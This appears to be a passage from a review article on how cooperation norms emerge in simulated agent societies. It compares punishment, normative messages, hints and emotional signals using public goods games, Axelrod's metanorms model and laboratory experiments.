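# Norm emergence in simulated agent societies: sanctions, messages, hints and emotional signals as drivers of cooperation

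## Norms, sanctions and messages, and how simulations test them

Norm emergence is the process by which members of a group come to behave alike, and to expect that behaviour of one another, without a central authority directing them. Computer scientists and social scientists study it with simulated societies, which are programs where many separate *agents* make their own decisions and react to what the others do. The agents usually face a cooperation problem, in which the group does best if everyone contributes but each member does better by leaving the work to the rest. Researchers vary how agents can respond to a member who doesn't contribute, for example by fining it, telling it what it ought to do, dropping a hint or showing anger, and compare how much cooperation follows.

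Studies of this kind disagree about which response works best, partly because authors use the same words in different senses and define success differently.

### What counts as a norm

A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a given situation, which people back with approval or disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* similarly defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, kept in place by social pressure. A common behaviour is not necessarily a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of tooth-brushing, which most people do in the morning but would do whatever they expected of their neighbours. A norm can also survive when hardly anyone acts on it. The same entry cites a study of the Ik people, among whom starving hunters went out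 alone to avoid sharing their prey, which makes sense only if the norm of sharing was still in force.

A convention is looser than a norm. When a phone call drops, for example, it does not matter who calls back, as long as only one person does. The philosopher David Lewis, quoted in *Interactions between social norms and incentive mechanisms in organizations* (2021), described such cases as ones where conforming serves each person's own interest provided the others conform too. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, distinguish the two by enforcement, since people can expect a reaction for breaking a norm but not for breaking a mere convention. The boundary is not fixed, though. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) lists arbitrary customs that people treat as serious matters, such as what colour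 to wear to a funeral or which hand to offer in greeting.

What most people do is also distinct from what most people approve of. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Bicchieri (2014) argues that people follow a social norm because they think others follow it and because they think others believe everyone should. If either belief is lost, compliance weakens. In Bicchieri's example, people can reasonably excuse not paying their dues by saying that nobody else pays, but the same kind of excuse fails for an atrocity because moral rules do not depend on what others do. People can also misjudge one another. In interviews described in the Stanford entry on social norms, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of their peers would.

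Simulations rarely capture all this. Most record behaviour and count a norm as having emerged once enough agents act the same way. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) treats "norm" and "convention" as interchangeable for this reason. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) sets the threshold at 90% of agents. This measure cannot distinguish a norm from a shared habit such as tooth-brushing. In their simulated pandemic, Tzeng and colleagues list vaccination among the norms that emerged, although the agents had no shared expectation about it and only learned that it benefited them.

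The word "emergence" can also overstate what a simulation shows. Tzeng and colleagues start their society with a ready-made rule that infected agents must stay out of public places. Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance*, likewise include some agents who already hold a norm of cooperation, and they state that they do not study how norms arise. Such experiments measure how a rule spreads and how well agents follow it, but do not show where it came from.

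### Four ways to respond to a violation

Suppose the housemates in a shared flat expect one another to wash up after cooking. Ben leaves a dirty pan in the sink, and Ana finds it.

Ana could make Ben put five euros in the house kitty. This is a *material sanction*, a reaction that changes the target's payoff. Rewards are also material sanctions, such as cooking Ben dinner after a week of clean pans. *Punishment* is the negative kind, and it often lowers the punisher's payoff too. Ana, for example, has to chase Ben for the money and sit through the argument.

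A person who tells another that everyone should wash up straight away, because the next person needs the sink, is sending a *normative message*, an explicit statement of what one should do or what follows from a violation. Messages differ in content. In *Punish and Voice*, a laboratory experiment by Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013), a player could name the amount that others should contribute and pick one of three reasons: everyone is better off that way, it is the right thing to do, or there will be consequences for those who fall short. Tzeng and colleagues call a message a "tell". It specifies a cause and an effect, where the effect is a possible reward or punishment, so it works partly by predicting a sanction.

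Ana might say nothing and scrub the pan herself, noisily, while Ben is in the room. This is a *hint*, an implicit sign of approval or disapproval. Ben has to work out that she objects and what she objects to, and he can get it wrong, since Ana may just be in a bad mood. *A theory of appropriateness* adds that people must learn which gestures count as disapproval in their own society, and that an outsider may miss them.

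Or Ana's face may show disgust when she sees the sink, and Ben may feel guilty. These are *emotional signals*, which are expressed or felt emotions triggered by keeping or breaking a norm. The simulation study *Noe* (2021) treats expressions of disdain, annoyance or disgust as penalties in their own right. People can feel guilt even when no one is watching. In Bicchieri's account, guilt and shame at the mere thought of a violation can enforce a norm in place of other people's reactions.

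Hints and emotional signals overlap, since a cold look is both. Tzeng and colleagues separate them by their effect on a simulated agent. An expressed emotion changes the agent's reward immediately, while a hint also changes its estimate of possible later penalties. The labels have changed between versions of this work. The simulated society labelled "Hint" in Tzeng's 2023 doctoral defence slides, *Human Centricity and Norm Awareness in Cognitive Systems*, matches the one labelled "Emote" in the 2024 paper.

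In all four cases, bystanders may change their behavior too. A third housemate who sees Ana fine Ben, or hears her lecture him, may wash up more carefully even if they have never left a pan in the sink.

### Opposite uses of the word "sanction"

In ordinary English "to sanction" can mean to approve or to penalise, and researchers have added further senses. In *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues use the word for any positive or negative reaction meant to promote compliance with a norm. Their examples include fines, lawsuits, thanking someone, spreading a bad reputation and blaming oneself.

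Villatoro and colleagues use "sanction" far more narrowly. For them, a punishment only imposes a cost, whereas a sanction imposes a cost and signals that the target has broken a norm. Andrighetto and colleagues follow the same usage, and the "sanction" condition in their experiment is the one that offers both penalty points and messages. Tzeng and colleagues define sanctions broadly enough to include expressions of emotion, but in their experiment "sanction" means only the penalty, a forced quarantine.

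Andrighetto and colleagues report that "sanction" works better than punishment, and Tzeng and colleagues report that adding hints works better than "sanction" alone. These findings are consistent because "sanction" means more than a plain penalty in the first study and only a plain penalty in the second. In both studies, the plain penalty does worse than the richer alternative.

From here on, *material sanction* means any reaction that changes the target's payoff, *punishment* means one that lowers it, and *combined enforcement* means punishment that comes with a normative message. These terms apply even where the original papers use different ones.

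### The public goods game and the common-pool resource game

Most of the experiments use some version of the *public goods game*. In a standard form, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who put nothing in. A player's earnings are therefore:

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions)

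A token that a player keeps is worth 1 to that player. The same token in the pot is worth only 0.4 to the player who gave it, but 1.6 to the group. If each player gives either everything or nothing, the results look like this:

| Players who give all 20 tokens | Earnings of each giver | Earnings of each withholder | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
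| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

Whatever the others do, a player earns 12 tokens more by withholding than by giving. If all four withhold, each ends up with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they would get if all gave. But Bicchieri notes that people in repeated games of this kind tend to start by cooperating and stop once cooperation turns out to be costly.

Researchers add enforcement as a further stage. In the experiment by Andrighetto and colleagues, groups of four played for 30 rounds. In one condition, players saw the contributions and could then assign each other player up to 10 punishment units. Each unit cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Punishing is itself a contribution, because one player pays and the whole group gains if the target then contributes more. Each player therefore has a reason to leave it to others.

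Villatoro and colleagues use the *prisoner's dilemma*, which has the same conflict between two players. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing.

In the *common-pool resource game*, players harvest from a shared stock and what they leave behind regrows, so each round's harvest affects the next. For example, suppose a full lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the stock left after fishing doubles each season up to that limit. Five fishers can take 10 tonnes each forever, because the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100. If they take 12 tonnes each, 40 tonnes remain and grow to 80, then 20 remain and grow to 40, which is too little for everyone's catch in the third season. In the public goods game, a group that cooperated badly in one round can start afresh in the next, but an empty lake stays empty, so a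 slow enforcement method may take effect only after the fish are gone.

### Four yardsticks

Studies evaluate enforcement by speed, level of cooperation, stability and net payoff. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another.

The speed of norm emergence is the time a society takes to reach a threshold, so it depends on where the researcher sets that threshold. A society that levels off at 85% never develops a norm under the 90% rule of Tzeng and colleagues, but it does under the definition in Tzeng's slides, which requires only a majority.

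The level of cooperation is either the average contribution or the share of agents who cooperate, which are not quite the same measure. Students in Andrighetto and colleagues' experiment could give any whole number of tokens from 0 to 20, whereas agents in the matching simulation gave a fixed amount or nothing. An average of 50% in the simulation means that half the agents are cooperating, but in the laboratory it could also mean that everyone is giving half.

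Stability is how well cooperation holds when conditions change. Andrighetto and colleagues made punishment and messages available in rounds 11 to 20, then withdrew both for the last ten rounds, which shows whether people cooperate only from fear of a penalty. Villatoro and colleagues kept enforcement running and, after 5,000 time steps, added between 10 and 500 new free riders to the population, which tests whether the habit of cooperating survives their arrival.

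Net payoff is what players earn after subtracting the cost of enforcement, and it can fall even when punishment raises contributions. Suppose punishment raises contributions in the four-player game from 5 tokens each to 10. Each player's earnings rise from 23 to 26, a gain of 12 tokens for the group. At the prices above, each punishment unit destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, so three units per round cancel the gain. Messages in the same experiment are free to send and receive, which is realistic for a short remark but gives them an advantage over punishment when the two are compared on net payoff.

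### Three kinds of agent

People can learn a norm by trying things out, by watching others or by being told. According to *(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation*, most simulations that used simple games to study how norms emerge had relied only on trying things out. Whether a message or hint can have any effect therefore depends on how the designer built the agent.

*Rule-based agents* follow instructions written by the researcher. In the model of Villatoro and colleagues, each agent's probability of cooperating depends on self-interest, which follows its recent payoffs, and on the *salience* of the norm, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how prominent the norm currently is for that agent. An agent recognises the norm only after it has received at least two normative messages from agents that follow the norm themselves and has observed ten actions that comply with the norm or defend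 it. After that, events raise or lower the salience by fixed weights. A bare punishment has a weight of 0.33, combined enforcement 0.99, an explicit statement of the norm 0.99, and a defector who goes unpunished −0.66.

Villatoro and colleagues tuned these weights with data from joint work with experimental economists, so they are not arbitrary. But the model assumes from the start that a penalty with a message has three times the normative force of one without. The simulation can show how much cooperation follows from that assumption, and at what cost, but it is weak evidence for the assumption itself.

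*Reinforcement-learning agents* start without such rules and learn from rewards. Tzeng and colleagues use Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. After every action it corrects the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

Here α sets how fast the agent learns and γ how much weight it gives to future rewards. The formula has no term for an "ought". A fine fits in easily as a negative reward, but a message or a hint must be turned into a number before it can influence the agent. *Reward shaping* does this by adding an extra reward, whose size the designer chooses, to the agent's own. In the pandemic simulation, a message has half the weight of an actual penalty and a hint has 30%.

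*Language-model agents* make their decisions and write their messages with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The program describes the situation to the model in words, often with notes on the agent's past, and the model's reply becomes the agent's action. *A theory of appropriateness* describes one way to organise this, in which the model answers in turn what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the agent is, and what such a person does in such a situation. Because these agents can read, a simulation can give them a reproach as text without converting it into points.

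van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, point out that classic agents have no background knowledge, whereas a language model has absorbed a great deal in training. When a group of language-model agents settles on a norm, the norm may have grown out of their interaction, or the model may have retrieved it from what people have written about fairness, taxes and washing up. Small differences in one agent's behaviour can also change the course of a whole simulation, so a single run is weak evidence.

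## Evolutionary models in which punishment is the only enforcement

Each agent in an evolutionary model starts with a fixed strategy, and strategies with higher payoffs leave more copies in the next generation. The agents do not reason about a norm or learn it from others. The copying can represent inheritance or people imitating whoever does well. When punishment is the only enforcement, the model tests whether punishing can persist even though it lowers the punisher's payoff and, if so, whether cooperation lasts.

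### Axelrod's norms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod published the best-known model of this kind in 1986. He said a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and often punish those they see acting otherwise. This definition refers only to behaviour, so the model doesn't need to represent agents' beliefs or expectations. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) described the model's rules in detail and reimplemented it in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*.

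Twenty agents take turns at a chance to defect, which in the shared flat would mean leaving a dirty pan in the sink. Each chance comes with a number S, drawn at random between 0 and 1, which is the probability that any particular other agent will see the defection. The agent knows S before it decides. Two inherited traits settle what it does:

- *Boldness* is the risk an agent will run. It defects whenever its boldness is higher than S, so an agent with boldness 0.3 leaves the pan only if each housemate has less than a 30% chance of noticing.
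- *Vengefulness* is the probability that an agent punishes a defection it has seen.

Each trait takes one of eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Axelrod used these payoffs:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| An agent cooperates | No change for anyone |
| An agent defects | +3 for the defector, −1 for each of the other 19 |
| An agent punishes a defector | −9 for the defector, −2 for the punisher |

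A generation lasts four rounds, and each agent gets one chance to defect per round. Agents whose total scores are at least one standard deviation above the average then leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Three binary digits encode each trait, and each digit has a 1% chance of flipping when an agent is copied, which produces about one mutation per generation.

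Axelrod ran the game five times, for 100 generations each, and got three different outcomes. He nevertheless concluded that over time boldness would rise, vengefulness would fall and the norm would collapse.

Suppose that everyone is fully vengeful. A defector gains 3 points and makes each of the 19 other players lose 1, which puts it 4 points ahead of each of them. Each of them sees the defection with probability S and punishes it if they do. Each punishment takes 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher. On average, the defector loses 171 × S points and each other player loses 2 × S, so the defector's lead shrinks by 169 × S. Defecting is therefore an advantage only when S is below 4/169, or about 2.4%.

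This state does not last, because an agent that never punishes saves 2 points whenever it sees a defection. Lenient agents therefore leave slightly more copies. Once enough agents are lenient, defecting becomes profitable and bold agents spread.

After the norm collapses, a single punisher cannot restore it. When everyone defects at every chance, each agent gains 3 points a round from its own defection and loses 19 from the others' defections, for a total of −16, compared with 0 under universal cooperation. A lone punisher sees about half of the other agents' 19 defections in a round and loses 19 points by punishing them, but each defector loses only 4.5 points on average. The punisher ends up 14.5 points behind everyone else and soon dies out.

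Galan and Izquierdo confirmed Axelrod's conclusion with much stronger evidence. They found mathematically that the only stable state is one in which agents are fully bold and not at all vengeful. In 1,000 runs of up to a million generations, the norm collapsed almost every time.

### Punishing those who do not punish

The norms game fails to sustain cooperation because of the *second-order free-rider problem*. As in the public goods game with punishment, each agent has a reason to leave the punishing to others. Agents who cooperate but never punish earn more than the punishers and gradually replace them, until nobody is left to deter defectors.

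Axelrod's remedy was a *metanorm*, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish violators. Suppose that Carla, a third housemate, sees Ben leave his pan and ignores it. In the metanorms game, each of the 18 agents other than Ben and Carla has the same probability S of noticing that she did nothing. Those who notice may punish her, which again takes 9 points from her and 2 from the punisher. A single trait, vengefulness, determines how readily an agent punishes both defectors and those who, like Carla, ignore a defection.

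If S is 0.5 and everyone is vengeful, about nine agents notice that Carla didn't punish, so she saves 2 points but loses about 81. Axelrod again ran five simulations of 100 generations, and the norm took hold in all five. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough. Researchers have since tried metanorms with language-model agents.

### What the re-implementation overturned

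Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorms game 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and then varied the assumptions one at a time.

| Version of the metanorms game | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Axelrod's settings, after 100 generations | Established in almost every run |
| Axelrod's settings, in the long run | Usually collapsed |
| Mutation rate cut from 1% to 0.1% | Collapsed much sooner and rarely recovered |
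| Cost and size of punishment for non-punishers both cut to a tenth | Collapsed quickly and stayed that way |
| Copying by random tournament | Collapsed quickly, almost without exception |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | Established in almost every run |

Mutation can turn any population into any other, so the long-run share of time that the system spends in each state does not depend on the starting conditions.

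The norm collapses because enforcement becomes unnecessary and then unprofitable. Timid agents defect only when they are very unlikely to be seen, so anyone who ignores the defection is also unlikely to be seen. If S, the chance of being seen, is 1%, Carla loses an average of 18 × 0.01 × 9 = 1.6 points by ignoring a defection, which is less than the 2 points she would lose by punishing it. Lenient agents therefore score higher, and average vengefulness falls. This makes ignoring defections even safer, because the same trait governs punishment of both defectors and agents who ignore defections.

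The same mechanism explains the seemingly paradoxical result for a higher temptation. If defecting brings 10 points, agents gain from it up to S = 11/169, or about 6.5%. They defect a little more often and more visibly, so those who ignore defections are caught more often. At S = 5%, an agent loses 8.1 points by ignoring a defection, and vengefulness stays high. Metanorms may therefore work better for rules that people are often tempted to break.

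The mutation rate also matters, because when nobody defects, every agent earns the same and chance decides whose vengefulness is passed on. Frequent mutations keep producing a few defectors for vengeful agents to punish, which keeps vengefulness advantageous. At the lower rate, only about one mutation occurs every eight generations, so the population has time to drift towards leniency between mutations. Random tournament selection, in which the program repeatedly draws two agents and copies the better earner, makes copying more random and lets the population drift further.

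Galan and Izquierdo also consider Axelrod's payoffs extreme. In one round an agent can gain at most 3 points from temptation but lose up to 171 for defecting and up to 3,078 for failing to punish. They cite Yamagishi and Takahashi's observation that people may grumble at someone who comes late to a meeting but rarely at colleagues who don't grumble. Lighter penalties for non-punishers, which they regard as more realistic, reverse Axelrod's conclusion.

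Axelrod drew the right conclusion from his five runs of the norms game, although their results visibly disagreed. His five runs of the metanorms game all agreed, but his conclusion from them held only for the short term. The error came from stopping at 100 generations, so more runs of the same length would have given the same answer with greater confidence. Galan and Izquierdo do not blame Axelrod, since nobody in 1986 had the computing power for their analysis.

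Results from a million generations may not apply to real societies, whose rules and circumstances change much faster. Galan and Izquierdo reply that the model does not fix how long a generation lasts in real time. They add that a short run can show only that metanorms delay a collapse, which is fairly clear without a model. The objection also has little force against the variant with lighter penalties, because the norm failed early there.

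### Other ways to pay for punishment

Metanorms move the second-order problem up a level, since someone must now give up some payoff to punish the non-punishers. In Axelrod's model, agents do so only because a single trait controls both kinds of punishment. If separate traits controlled them, an agent could get a higher payoff by punishing defectors but ignoring non-punishers. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without that link. Yamagishi and Takahashi proposed linking cooperation to punishment instead, which makes it harder for a cooperator to leave enforcement to others. Brain research by de Quervain and colleagues also suggests that people enjoy punishing wrongdoers, which might offset part of what they lose by doing it.

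*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) adds an institution with its own budget to a model in which punishers and rewarders evolve side by side. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the model of Villatoro and colleagues, and each follows one of four strategies. Plain cooperators and defectors only play the game. Punishers cooperate and pay ε to take δ from each defector they meet, while rewarders cooperate and pay ε to give δ to each cooperator they meet.

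If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, two equations describe the second-order problem:

punisher's payoff = plain cooperator's payoff − ε × share of defectors

rewarder's payoff = plain cooperator's payoff − ε × share of cooperators of all kinds

If ε is 0.6 and 10% of the population defects, punishers earn 0.06 points per game less than plain cooperators, and rewarders earn 0.54 less. As defectors become rarer, the punishers' disadvantage shrinks and the rewarders' grows. Once no defectors remain, punishers and plain cooperators earn the same, so the share of punishers can drift downwards, as vengefulness did in the metanorms game.

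Nguyen and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on a square grid, where each agent played its four neighbours and tended to copy those who earned more. They assigned the four strategies with equal probability, so about 75% of agents cooperated at the start, and ran the model for 100,000 steps. The institution either rewarded or fined whichever strategies the researchers chose, at 1 point per targeted agent.

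At a cost of 0.6, cooperation fell towards zero under every policy when the impact δ was 0.4 or 1. The policies made a difference only when δ was 3, five times the cost. Cooperation was then highest when the institution rewarded punishers, alone or together with the other cooperative types. Rewarding plain cooperators worked no better than having no institution, because plain cooperators do nothing to restrain defectors.

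Institutional fines worked best when they targeted only defectors. Even then, fewer than 25% of agents still cooperated, less than a third of the initial level. Fining the punishers brought cooperation close to zero, below the level without any institution. Defectors survived under every policy.

Punishers increased cooperation the most, but rewarders did more for social welfare, which Nguyen and colleagues measure as the population's total payoff minus what the institution spends. Each punishment lowers the total payoff, while a reward raises it whenever the recipient gains more than the giver loses.

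These results depend on an institution that does not play the game, so selection never removes it, however many points it spends. Its bonus of 1 point also exceeds the 0.6 points a punisher gives up, which explains why punishers displaced plain cooperators when the institution rewarded only enforcers. The model thus solves the second-order problem by assuming that an outside party covers the punishers' losses.

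Nguyen and colleagues report that cooperation declined throughout the runs under institutional fines, so the fines slowed the loss without reversing it. Cooperation might have fallen further in longer runs. They also left out mutation, so a strategy that disappears from the grid never returns.

### Norms that need no punisher

Some norms survive without enforcement because no one gains by breaking them. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) analyses such norms in the game of chicken, building on a 2019 theory by Morsky and Akçay. Two drivers approach a crossing. If both stop, each earns 3 points. If only one stops, that driver earns 1 and the other earns 3.5. If both go, they crash and earn nothing.

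Suppose a traffic light shows each driver a colour. Both see red 40% of the time, and one sees red and the other green in the remaining 60%. A driver who sees red knows that the other also sees red with probability 4/7. If the other driver obeys the light, stopping earns 2.14 points on average and going earns 2.00. A driver who sees green knows that the other has red, so going is better. Both drivers therefore obey out of self-interest and earn 2.55 points on average. Without the light, the best they could do by independently choosing at random would be 2.33.

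In this theory a norm has two parts, a rule for how to act on each signal and a belief about how the other player acts. With two signals and two actions there are 16 norms. The "fitness landscape" is the average payoff each norm's rule earns against the others, and norms with higher payoffs spread. Puelma Touzel started populations from many random mixtures of norms and found that most came to follow the signal. But when the traffic light seldom told both drivers to stop, a sizeable share of starting mixtures led to the opposite norm, in which drivers go on red and stop on green. In the settings most favourable to the signal, followers earned up to 1.8 times as much as players who chose at random.

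This makes following the light a convention in the sense described earlier. No signal could make cooperation a convention in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, where defecting always gives a higher payoff. Cooperation in those games needs either enforcement or agents who care about something other than their own payoff.

### Agents that evolve a preference for norms

People often follow a norm for its own sake. In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, Gavrilets and Richerson (2017) call a norm internalised when acting on it has become an end in itself rather than merely a way to avoid sanctions, and they model how this tendency could have evolved. Kido and Takezawa (2024) extend their model in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*.

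Their agents live in groups of 16 and play 40 rounds, in which each can cooperate, punish defectors, do both or do neither. From time to time an agent revises its strategy and picks whatever would have served it best against the others' last choices. Unlike Axelrod's agents, it can therefore respond to punishment during its own lifetime. What counts as best depends on an inherited trait α, the weight it gives to the norm. Leaving conformity aside, an agent maximises:

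(1 − α) × material payoff + α × (value the norm places on the chosen actions)

If the norm gives punishing a value of 1, punishing adds 0.3 to what an agent with α = 0.3 is maximising, so the agent is willing to punish as long as it loses less than 0.43 points by doing so. An agent with α = 0 punishes only if doing so increases its own payoff.

A preference for following the norm puts an individual at a disadvantage, because an agent that ignores the norm earns more than its neighbours. The preference can spread only because Kido and Takezawa also let groups compete. Groups with more cooperation leave more copies of themselves, and half of each group's members then move to other groups. The simulations ran for 30,000 generations under 121 combinations of the values assigned to cooperating and punishing in the norm.

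Cooperation evolved only when the norm placed enough value on punishing relative to cooperating. In those cases, more than 80% of agents cooperated, 30% to 50% punished, and α settled between 0.2 and 0.4. When the norm set the value of cooperating at the maximum of 1 and that of punishing at 0.5, only about 3% cooperated. Kido and Takezawa suggest that free riders exploit agents who have internalized a norm of cooperation, so a norm that places too much value on cooperation can undermine it.

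The typical cooperative society in the model contained two kinds of agent. Some had internalised the norm and punished even when it lowered their own payoffs. The others cared only about payoffs and cooperated to avoid being punished, so the society still needed enforcement. The evolved preference solves the second-order problem directly, because the punishers want to punish.

Kido and Takezawa then added conformity, a preference for doing what most of the group does. Conformity did not evolve when agents began with almost none of it. In a further version agents started out fairly conformist, on the assumption that the trait had already proved useful in other areas of life. Cooperation then emerged under many more norms, and the runs fell into two clusters:

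| Type of society | Agents who cooperate | Agents who punish |
|---|---|---|
| Based mainly on punishment | 86% | 48% |
| Based mainly on conformity | 39% | 10% |

Conformity therefore needs much less enforcement, but it produces less than half as much cooperation. The comparison is imperfect because the second type was common where the norm did little to encourage punishing or did not encourage cooperating at all. Conformist societies were also fragile, because conformists copy whatever is common, including defection, so a drop in cooperation can lead to further drops.

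Many runs passed through both stages. In one, groups first cooperated through conformity, with hardly any punishers. Cooperation then fell temporarily to about 50%, and by roughly the 2,500th generation a society with many punishers and little conformity had taken over. Kido and Takezawa describe conformity as a scaffold that helps punishment evolve.

The researchers fix what the norm values from the start, so this model, too, does not show where a norm comes from. They also let groups multiply according to how much their members cooperate, which builds in an advantage for cooperation at the group level.

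### Costs without meaning

In Axelrod's model, a defector that loses 9 points to punishment keeps the same boldness for the rest of its life but is less likely to leave copies. Losing 9 points for defecting has the same effect on selection as losing 9 points for failing to punish another defector. Punishment in such a model changes which agents survive, but no agent learns a rule from it.

A normative message would have no effect in the norms game, because only payoffs influence the next generation and messages do not change payoffs. Kido and Takezawa's agents adjust their behaviour within a lifetime and may value the norm, but they also cannot tell one another what it requires.

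The costs also do not explain why a society punishes one thing and not another. Kido and Takezawa cite Boyd and Richerson's argument that punishment can stabilise any behaviour, which would include harmful or pointless ones. In these models, the researcher decides which actions are punished, and that decision replaces the shared understanding people would need to agree on it.

The review *Modelling social norms* describes a model by Gavrilets in which agents weigh their material payoff against four kinds of discomfort: acting against their own view of what is right, expecting disapproval from peers, behaving differently from peers and disobeying an authority. After each round, agents revise their beliefs about what others do and approve of. In a model like this, a fine could change the material payoff and a reproach could change the expected disapproval, so the two could have different effects.

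## Punishment, messages and both, in the laboratory and in matching simulations

Punishment without a message only changes an agent's payoffs. To find out what a message adds, researchers based mainly in Barcelona and Rome built agents that track a norm as well as their payoffs. They also ran laboratory experiments in Valencia, where students had the same means of enforcement as the simulated agents.

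### The salience model

In the model of Villatoro and colleagues, each agent has an *individual drive*, based on self-interest, to repeat whatever benefited it. It also has a *normative drive*, which depends on how salient the norm is.

The individual drive changes after every round:

new drive = old drive + direction × (payoff this round − payoff last round) ÷ (highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff)

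The direction is +1 if the agent has just cooperated and −1 if it has defected, so a higher drive means more cooperation. For example, an agent earns 3 points from mutual cooperation, then defects against a cooperator in the next round and earns 5. If payoffs span 5 points, its drive falls by 0.4. If the partner then fines it 3 points, it ends up with 2, less than it earned the round before, and its drive rises by 0.2 instead. A fine of 5 leaves it with nothing and raises the drive by 0.6.

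Salience follows a different rule:

new salience = old salience + (sum of the weights of all cues) ÷ (number of neighbours × a normalising constant)

Besides the enforcement cues described earlier, an agent's own choice counts for +0.99 if it complied and −0.99 if it did not, and each neighbour it sees complying adds 0.33. If a defector receives a fine without a message, its defection and the fine sum to −0.99 + 0.33 = −0.66, so the norm becomes less salient to it despite the fine. If it receives both, the cues cancel out and salience does not change.

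Two further assumptions favour combined enforcement. Agents become less inclined to use bare punishment when the number of defectors has risen since the last round, so this punishment weakens when the group needs it most. They become more inclined to use combined enforcement as the norm becomes more salient, and combined enforcement itself raises salience. Only agents who have recognised the norm can use combined enforcement, and the others can only impose fines.

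Enforcing lowers an agent's payoff, but the model leaves this loss out when it updates the agent's willingness to enforce. The second-order free-rider problem, which reduced punishment in Axelrod's norms game, therefore cannot arise here.

### Fines with and without a message in the simulations

In each time step, the program randomly pairs neighbouring agents for one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Agents who cooperated may then act against a partner who defected. Some agents, called *norm holders*, start with the cooperation norm.

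Villatoro and colleagues compared penalties of 3 and 5 points. Either penalty makes defecting against a cooperator less profitable than cooperating if punishment is certain. Cooperation spread under both kinds of enforcement with the 5-point penalty, but only under combined enforcement with the 3-point penalty.

The settings of an almost identical model with 100 agents, in Andrighetto and Villatoro's *The Normative Power of Sanction. A Simulation Model*, help explain the difference. Its agents start with a 50% probability of punishing. At that rate, defecting against a cooperator earns 3.5 points on average under the smaller penalty and 2.5 under the larger one, compared with 3 for cooperating. The smaller penalty therefore does not deter an agent that considers only its payoffs, and the normative drive has to supply the remaining motivation to cooperate.

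The number of norm holders this takes is much less certain. In the simulations of Villatoro and colleagues, 10 were enough to make the smaller penalty work. Those of Andrighetto and Villatoro needed at least 70 out of 100, which hardly shows a norm spreading through a population.

Combined enforcement was also cheaper, because agents had to use it less often. Villatoro and colleagues give these averages per time step:

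| Enforcement | Acts of enforcement | Average penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment, fixed penalty | 4.87 | 5.00 | 24.4 |
| Punishment, adjustable penalty | 2.11 | 5.16 | 10.9 |
| Combined, fixed penalty | 1.59 | 5.00 | 7.9 |
| Combined, adjustable penalty | 1.16 | 3.70 | 4.3 |

With fixed penalties, combined enforcement cost about a third as much as punishment alone. The paper's text gives the reduction as 32%, but by its own figures 32% is the share of the cost that remained, so the saving was about two thirds. In Andrighetto and Villatoro the saving was 17%. Combined enforcement was cheaper in both papers, but the size of the saving depends heavily on the details of the model.

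The adjustable penalty rises by 0.1 if the number of defectors is above a tolerated level and has not fallen since the previous step, and drops by 0.1 if the number has fallen or is below that level. Under punishment alone, this produces a cycle in which defectors stop defecting, the penalty shrinks until defecting is worthwhile again, defectors return, and the penalty rises again. The average penalty therefore ended up slightly above the fixed one. Under combined enforcement, the salient norm kept agents cooperating while the penalty fell, and the penalty settled at a lower level.

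Salience also protected cooperation against shocks. When new free riders joined a population with adjustable penalties, 100 of them were enough to destroy cooperation under punishment alone, whereas cooperation survived up to 200 under combined enforcement. Andrighetto and Villatoro tested a different shock by switching off all enforcement after step 600, and found that cooperation lasted longer among agents who had experienced combined enforcement. They call this an inertial effect and point out that it gives whoever runs the system time to restore control.

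Whether people react to explained and unexplained fines as these agents do is a matter for experiments.

### The same comparison with students

Andrighetto and colleagues recruited 144 undergraduates in Valencia in the spring of 2011 and paid them according to their earnings in the experiment. Each of the three conditions had 12 groups, which stayed together for all 30 rounds. Players had fixed identification numbers, so they could remember who had done what. Enforcement was possible only in rounds 11 to 20, when one condition allowed punishment, another allowed messages and the third allowed both.

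Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows:

| Condition | Before enforcement | During enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Punishment | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Both | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

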